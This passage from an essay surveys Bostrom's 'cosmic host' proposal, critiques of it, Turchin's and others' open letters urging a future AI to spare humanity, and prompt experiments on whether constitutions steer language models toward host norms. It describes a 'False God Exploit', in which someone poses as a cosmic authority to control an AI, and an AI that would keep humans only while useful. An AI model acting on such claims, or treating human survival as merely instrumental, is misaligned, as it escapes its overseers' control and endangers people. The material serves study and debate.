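which holds for any *x* below about 97%. His more detailed models allow for safety research that makes waiting worthwhile. They often favour moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In a foreword to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasises that other important factors would also bear on the best timeline.

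The 2026 paper makes a similar comparison of pauses and again favours one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, so this preference doesn't depend on a cosmic host. But Bostrom observes that any lead is now "a small number of months", so Scenario A, where the developer is a year ahead, looks unlikely.

### Testing the links

A LessWrong critique from March 2026 reconstructs the argument as a ladder of five rungs, each of which depends on those below it. It must make sense to treat aliens and superintelligences as rational agents. Some of them must be able to coordinate across enormous distances, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to find out what they are. To use an invented figure, if each rung had an 80% chance of holding given the ones below it, all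 five would have about a 33% chance of holding.

Bostrom could accept a number like that, since he says in his 2022 notes that cosmic cooperation seems worth some investment if it has even a small chance of working. That supports a small investment, but handing the future to an AI that defers to the host is a much larger commitment.

The critic doubts that alien minds would reason as we do. Octopuses and slime moulds get by with habits that suit their surroundings, and the critic cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver's view that human-like intelligence is a recent accident of evolution. Bostrom's definition partly answers this, because the host consists only of those whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. But a civilisation could be excellent at engineering and still never consider how distant strangers would respond to a favour.

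**Interest in others.** Powerful civilisations might also keep to themselves. The novelist Stanisław Lem imagined that they merge into their environment. Others might hide for fear of attack, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. Bostrom can reply that he says only that the host *may* care, and that the example of the parents with the serum shows someone can care a great deal without interfering. The critic argues that if only a small minority of powerful civilisations take an interest in other regions, their preferences have a weaker claim to be morally binding. We might still have prudential reasons to please them.

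The critic describes three ways norms could form. Civilisations that meet could negotiate, although messages would take very long to arrive and each side could check only what happens near the border. A strong civilisation could influence its neighbours, which takes fewer resources than ruling them. Or civilisations that never meet could coordinate by predicting each other. This includes evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent cooperates because its choice is evidence of how similar agents choose. ECL gets weaker as the agents become less alike, so it helps least where the host is most varied. Bostrom mentions both contact and mutual prediction but doesn't estimate how well either would work.

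**Norms and domination.** The critic defines a norm as a standard that the members of a group expect each other to follow and help to uphold. A rule that holds only because one party can impose it with almost no effort is domination. We might be wise to obey a dominant power, but that doesn't mean we owe it respect. Bostrom anticipates this worry in his 2022 notes. He points out that powerful people have always had more say in human norms, and that norms protecting the weak can develop anyway, for example when one elite faction needs popular support against another. This shows that decent norms can grow out of unequal power, but it doesn't show that cosmic norms have. His own train example also suggests that strength shouldn't decide which passenger controls the window, and the cosmic host corresponds to the stronger passenger.

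When the critic asked language models to discuss the paper, their responses included another objection, that talk of a host hides political questions about what humanity wants from superintelligence. For example, opponents of a global moratorium could use Bostrom's argument about delay to appeal to what the host supposedly wants, and nobody could check whether they were right. Bostrom's best defence is that he never claims the host's preferences settle the matter.

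### Deferring to norms that nobody knows

Bostrom would largely leave unknown norms for a superintelligence to work out. Like the Hail Mary, this points an AI at values that its makers can't state, and it raises the same problem of specifying the target. "Cosmic host" may be harder to define for a machine than "superintelligence", because it also covers gods and requires a judgement about who dominates all of existence. The critic questions whether an AI could discover the norms by reasoning alone, without observing another civilisation.

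Bostrom suggests that in the meantime we could keep our options open by saving resources until we hear from the host or come closer to matching its knowledge. But he says some prudential reasons for good behaviour depend on not knowing our own position, much as people might choose fairer rules before they learn whom the rules will favour. A better-informed humanity might find that it can get away with ignoring the norms, so the host might care about what we decide now.

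The critic has gone further than Bostrom in guessing the norms, which might include keeping one's beliefs accurate, giving weight to every being that can be harmed, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperating, and avoiding irreversible steps. Most of these are good advice whether or not there is a host. Cosmic norms add little to an AI's design if they match what we already believe, and we have almost no evidence about any that don't. Bostrom's most distinctive guesses, that we should build superintelligence and place resources under cosmic control, are also the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

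A more cautious design would give cosmic norms a small weight in the AI's decisions and increase that weight only as evidence for the norms grows, so a wrong guess about the host would do limited damage. The critic suggests doing this through a "moral parliament", which models competing moral views as parties that hold seats and bargain with each other.

### If the norms do not favour humans

In 2022 Bostrom wanted the good cosmic citizen to cherish its makers and look after us in our old age, adding that "a little might go a long way". That care is less secure in the 2024 version, because the host's norms determine how much the AI may keep for us. If they allot nothing to humans, an AI that follows them will give us nothing. An AI that would shut itself down to please the host might also sacrifice us to please it.

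Bostrom suggests that humans might be protected by a cosmic welfare norm, by an allowance of influence for every civilisation, or by a generous member of the host that donates some of its own influence. All of these depend on how unknown beings behave. Builders could instead give the AI a separate, fixed goal of keeping humans safe and reasonably well off. The AI would no longer defer completely, but Bostrom leaves room for that when he writes that the host may well welcome an AI that isn't fully aligned with it, provided the AI is a decent and cooperative citizen.

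Lincoln Cannon, a founding member of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, is more confident that the host is kind. (Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities.) In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, Cannon (2024) argues that the host functions as God, whatever we call it. He goes through Bostrom's paper point by point and finds parallels in Mormon teaching. For instance, he compares the host's restraint to that of a God who gave up power over the world so that people could exercise agency and learn to become like God. He also restates Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host". Cannon considers this God entirely natural, so he regards Bostrom, who allows for supernatural members, as more generous to theism than he is. In Mindplex, Prisco agrees that the host must be natural, and speculates that superintelligences we create in the future could act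 on the present through loops in time, which Bostrom does not propose.

Cannon expects kindness on the grounds that intelligences tend to cooperate when their power is roughly equal, and that cooperation taken to its limit is practically indistinguishable from compassion. This might explain why superintelligences would treat each other well, but it gives much less reassurance about how they would treat humans, who are nowhere near their equals.

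## Messages to future AI and tests on language models

Bostrom's proposals give an AI a goal, so they depend on whoever builds it. Someone can write a message to a future AI without the builders' help. The writer takes the AI's goals as fixed, even if its only goal is to make paperclips, and argues that sparing humanity would help the AI achieve them.

Alexey Turchin of the Foundation Science for Life Extension wrote one of the most elaborate messages, *Message to Any Future AI*. He entered an early version for an AI alignment prize (Turchin, 2017), and a later version offers about 40 arguments (Turchin, 2021). He writes mainly for a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent.

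Turchin cites Bostrom's 2014 paper and sees both approaches as giving an AI a reason to treat humans well because some other powerful being might be trading with it, simulating it or watching it. He adds that Bostrom's proposal contains no message. He also sees an advantage in persuading an AI to be benevolent, because builders who try to define benevolence will probably get it wrong, whereas an AI that finds benevolence useful can work out for itself what it involves. But such an AI would only have to be as kind as its supposed observers require.

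Two other letters build on Turchin's. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023), is shorter and cites Bostrom's Hail Mary paper in its section on aliens. Kanad Chakrabarti's *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) reworks that letter to make it less human-centred. It cites both the Hail Mary paper and *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, and refers readers to Soares for doubts about acausal trade.

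### The arguments and the AIs they could move

**Keeping options open.** Killing everyone is irreversible, and an AI that expects to learn much more may later find a use for humans. Turchin argues that waiting would take little material. He allows 10 tons of space station per person, or about 100 billion tons for everyone, which is roughly one part in 10^11 of the easily available matter in the inner solar system. The AI may lose more from the delay than from the material. A commenter on his draft guessed that saving humans would delay the AI's expansion by a month and lose it one part in 10^10 of its potential.

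This argument could persuade a patient AI that is unsure what it will need, but it has less force for an AI that understands humans well. A commenter on the letter by Miller and colleagues replied in the role of an AI that wants only worthless squiggles. The AI would keep humans until it knew they were no help, and the commenter warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long".

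The argument also doesn't protect many people. Vladimir Slepnev, who replied to Turchin's prize entry, thought it justified keeping only a handful of humans as "lab rats". A LessWrong rebuttal that reuses the title *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* likewise accepts some reasons to keep humans, but not nearly as many as are alive now. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced storage could hold the information about humanity, so an AI could preserve much of the option without keeping any humans alive.

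**Simulation.** Turchin's main argument is that the AI may be in a simulation that tests how it treats its makers. He gives a 50% chance that it is in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation tests its behaviour, and a 10% chance that such a test is about violence towards its creators:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

An AI that fails the test might lose everything, so Turchin thinks it should be willing to use up to 0.5% of its resources to pass. He estimates that benevolence would take at most a millionth of its resources, which is 5,000 times less. But the three probabilities are guesses, and the calculation includes only simulators who reward kindness. Other simulators might want to see how fast an AI can expand, or might switch off AIs that are easy to manipulate.

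Donald Hobson raised a different objection. If an AI cares only about the real world, and nothing it does in a simulation affects the real world, it should act as if it were in the real world. Turchin answers that aliens might be watching a real AI too, and that developers may test an AI in a simulation before releasing it. The second answer is better, because the AI's conduct in the test would determine whether it ever gets to make real paperclips. But that answer doesn't apply to an AI that is sure it has already been released.

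The idea of deterring an AI this way goes back to Rolf Nelson, who promised in 2007 that a future friendly AI would simulate rogue AIs and switch off any that destroyed humanity. Matolcsi later proposed offering AIs planets instead of threatening to shut them down.

Miller and colleagues suggest that aliens might judge the AI by how it treated the species that made it. If it seized human property, other AIs might expect it to break agreements with them. These concerns could influence an AI that expects to meet equals, but not one that is confident it is alone or can hide what it did. The aliens in the letter may be watching Earth now or may meet the AI later, whereas most of the superintelligences in Bostrom's Hail Mary are permanently out of reach.

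**Acausal trade.** In their letter, Miller and colleagues also appeal to the trade that Soares doubted, in which humans in other branches of history reward the AI for sparing us. They suggest that those humans could learn what to offer by creating similar AIs. Only an AI that accepts acausal reasoning and cares what happens in other branches has a reason to take part.

Turchin proposed a simpler bargain in which humans build the AI and it repays them with benevolence. Slepnev objected that each side of an acausal deal has to verify the other, and that humans will build the AI without checking whether it will repay them, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its side of the deal. Turchin accepted that the deal had little chance of working without a threat like Nelson's.

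Turchin lists several systems that no message would influence, including an automated economy with no single agent in charge, an AI that ignores all very small probabilities, and an AI that wrongly believes it is already benevolent. He estimates about a 1% chance that his message will make an unsafe AI safer.

A commenter on the letter by Miller and colleagues worried that it could replace extinction with something worse, since an AI could keep people alive in misery. Turchin's minimum standard for benevolence includes preventing unbearable suffering, and he argues that torture would spoil any trade with aliens. Chakrabarti's definition of the outcome the AI should avoid covers enslavement and increased suffering as well as death.

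### Persuasion or training?

Miller and colleagues invite readers to share copies of their letter so that it enters the training data of future AIs. One commenter thought it would be too late to argue with a finished superintelligence, but saw a small chance that such texts could shape an AI during training.

If the letter works that way, it becomes a weak and uncontrolled form of value loading, because training shapes what a model is disposed to do. It is then more than a list of reasons for an AI whose goals are already fixed. The letter would be a tiny part of the training text, mixed with everything else people write about AI. Turchin worries that the existing literature, with its detailed accounts of AIs that deceive their makers and take over, is already a dangerous message.

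Developers can also put a text directly into a model's prompt, which makes the text's effect much easier to measure. Chakrabarti did this with cosmic norms in *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a 2026 companion project to the critique in *What can we say about the cosmic host*.

### Evidential cooperation

The project examines whether written instructions can steer models towards evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that similar agents will too. ECL requires only that the agents' decisions are similar enough and that each has some idea of what the others value. Agents don't have to predict a particular partner, as they would in acausal trade.

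A prisoner's dilemma shows how similar they must be. In the version from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a 2026 LessWrong post, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Let *p* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever you make. Your expected scores are:

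Cooperate: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

Defect: *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 2 = 2 − 2*p*

Evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence about the other player's, recommends cooperating when *p* is above 3/4. Causal decision theory, which counts only what your choice causes, recommends defecting whatever *p* is. The dispute is still open. For example, a commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* replies that the standard cases against causal decision theory show only that it sometimes gives advice some people dislike.

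### Putting the cosmic host in a prompt

Chakrabarti began with a 37-clause imitation of the early constitution that Anthropic described for its Claude models. (A constitution here is a document that sets out the values a model should follow.) Six simulated delegates proposed amendments. Five represented schools of human ethics, such as Kantianism and virtue ethics, and the sixth the cosmic host. Language models then combined the amendments into one constitution that gave the host 10% credence and another that gave it 90%.

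Models also wrote 30 scenarios that drew on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, the tested model chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. Chakrabarti compared the model's choices with and without a constitution in the prompt, usually over three runs.

Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's option 18% of the time without a constitution and 35% of the time with the 90% constitution. Each condition had 90 answers, from three runs of 30 scenarios, so the 17-point rise is only about 15 answers. Answers to the same scenario aren't independent. If the model gave the same answer to a scenario in all three runs, different choices on five scenarios would account for the whole rise.

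By a rough calculation, with 90 independent answers per condition, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) would be about 6.5 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 17-point rise. With only 30, the standard error would be about 11 points, and chance could reasonably explain the rise. Comparing the answers scenario by scenario might give a clearer result.

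The 10% constitution lowered Gemini's share of host-favouring answers by 15 points, to about 3%. Both documents discuss the host, so Gemini was probably responding to more than the mention of aliens and simulations.

The other companies' models moved much less. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted 3 points towards the host, or about three answers. Opus 4.5 shifted 4 points towards the host but 15 towards reducing suffering, so it did respond to the constitution, but not to the part about the host. GPT-5.4 barely moved, and GPT-5.1 moved away from the host.

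Chakrabarti also wrote a constitution with no cosmic language, instructing the model to choose as if it were setting a policy for all similar agents. The table shows how many percentage points each constitution added to the host's share of answers.

| Model | 90% constitution | No cosmic language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 | +20 |

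The reasoning about policies may explain most of the effect, but this constitution also left out the protections for human welfare and the rule that preventing severe suffering comes first. That rule clearly affected the models' choices. In "Empathy Engine", a scenario involving trillions of suffering simulated minds, several models chose the host's option without a constitution but rejected it when given the 90% constitution. A version of Qwen3 that reasons step by step argued that tolerating torture would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation.

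Chakrabarti also gave some models separate questions about decision theory. The 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro towards evidential answers by 29 points and Opus 4.5 by 12. Opus 4.5 therefore became more open to the reasoning behind ECL while remaining almost as unwilling to side with the host. The two are compatible because an agent can cooperate with distant strangers without letting the most powerful of them set the rules.

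### Objections from the models

The project also includes long conversations between models about Bostrom's paper. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 debated a copy of itself. One copy had instructions to be slightly more sympathetic to the host, but it had largely stopped defending it by turn 24. Its opponent argued that aliens and simulators call for different kinds of deference. It said we might obey powerful aliens out of prudence, but learning that we live in a simulation would force us to rethink what our values mean, and we couldn't simply leave that to the simulators.

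Gemini's replies included the worry that we might train an AI for a cooperative universe and then release it into a hostile one, where announcing our willingness to trade would invite attack. They also described a "False God Exploit", in which someone poses as the host to control an AI that defers to it. Turchin's message is close to a working example of this exploit. He lists several claims about himself and asserts that at least one is true. The list includes the claim that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation and that all future "simulation prophets" are phony. He says he is doing this to stop people with worse motives from using the same trick, but an AI that believed him could presumably believe one of them too.

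These objections are worth considering regardless of their source, but the conversations are weak evidence of the models' values. In two panel discussions, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the 10% constitution expressed 90% credence, although the other models quoted the correct figure. Chakrabarti could not reproduce the error in late March.

### From prompts to trained values

The experiment shows that a page of text can change some models' answers to invented dilemmas, but not what would happen if developers trained a model on the same text, or whether the model would act on its answers when something was at stake. As a control, Chakrabarti suggests giving Gemini a constitution of the same length and style with its decision theory scrambled. If the scrambled version changed the answers just as much, the reasoning would not explain the shift.

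It is even harder to draw conclusions from the test about a superintelligence, which might work out things about other civilisations that today's models can't. The models in the test only had to recognise the option that another language model had written to represent cosmic norms, so even perfect scores wouldn't show that an AI could discover real ones.

The results also go out of date quickly. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was less inclined towards the host both with and without the 90% constitution. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* covers newer models, but only their views on decision theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its reasoning, so it generally cooperates with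 a copy. These models may therefore be more open to acausal arguments, but the results for Opus 4.5 suggest that this needn't make them favour the host.

The same post reports a direct test of training, in which the experimenters had copies of the model Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against each other and scored each response relative to others from the same batch. Defectors always scored at least as well as the batch average, so training reinforced defection and the causal reasoning behind it. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct when asked in the abstract. On a set of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from purely evidential to purely causal, and two moved the other way.

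The games were artificial, and according to the post, ordinary training might have a much weaker effect that developers might easily override. But if training among competing agents pushes models towards causal decision theory, it could unintentionally undermine both the letters' acausal arguments and Bostrom's cookie.
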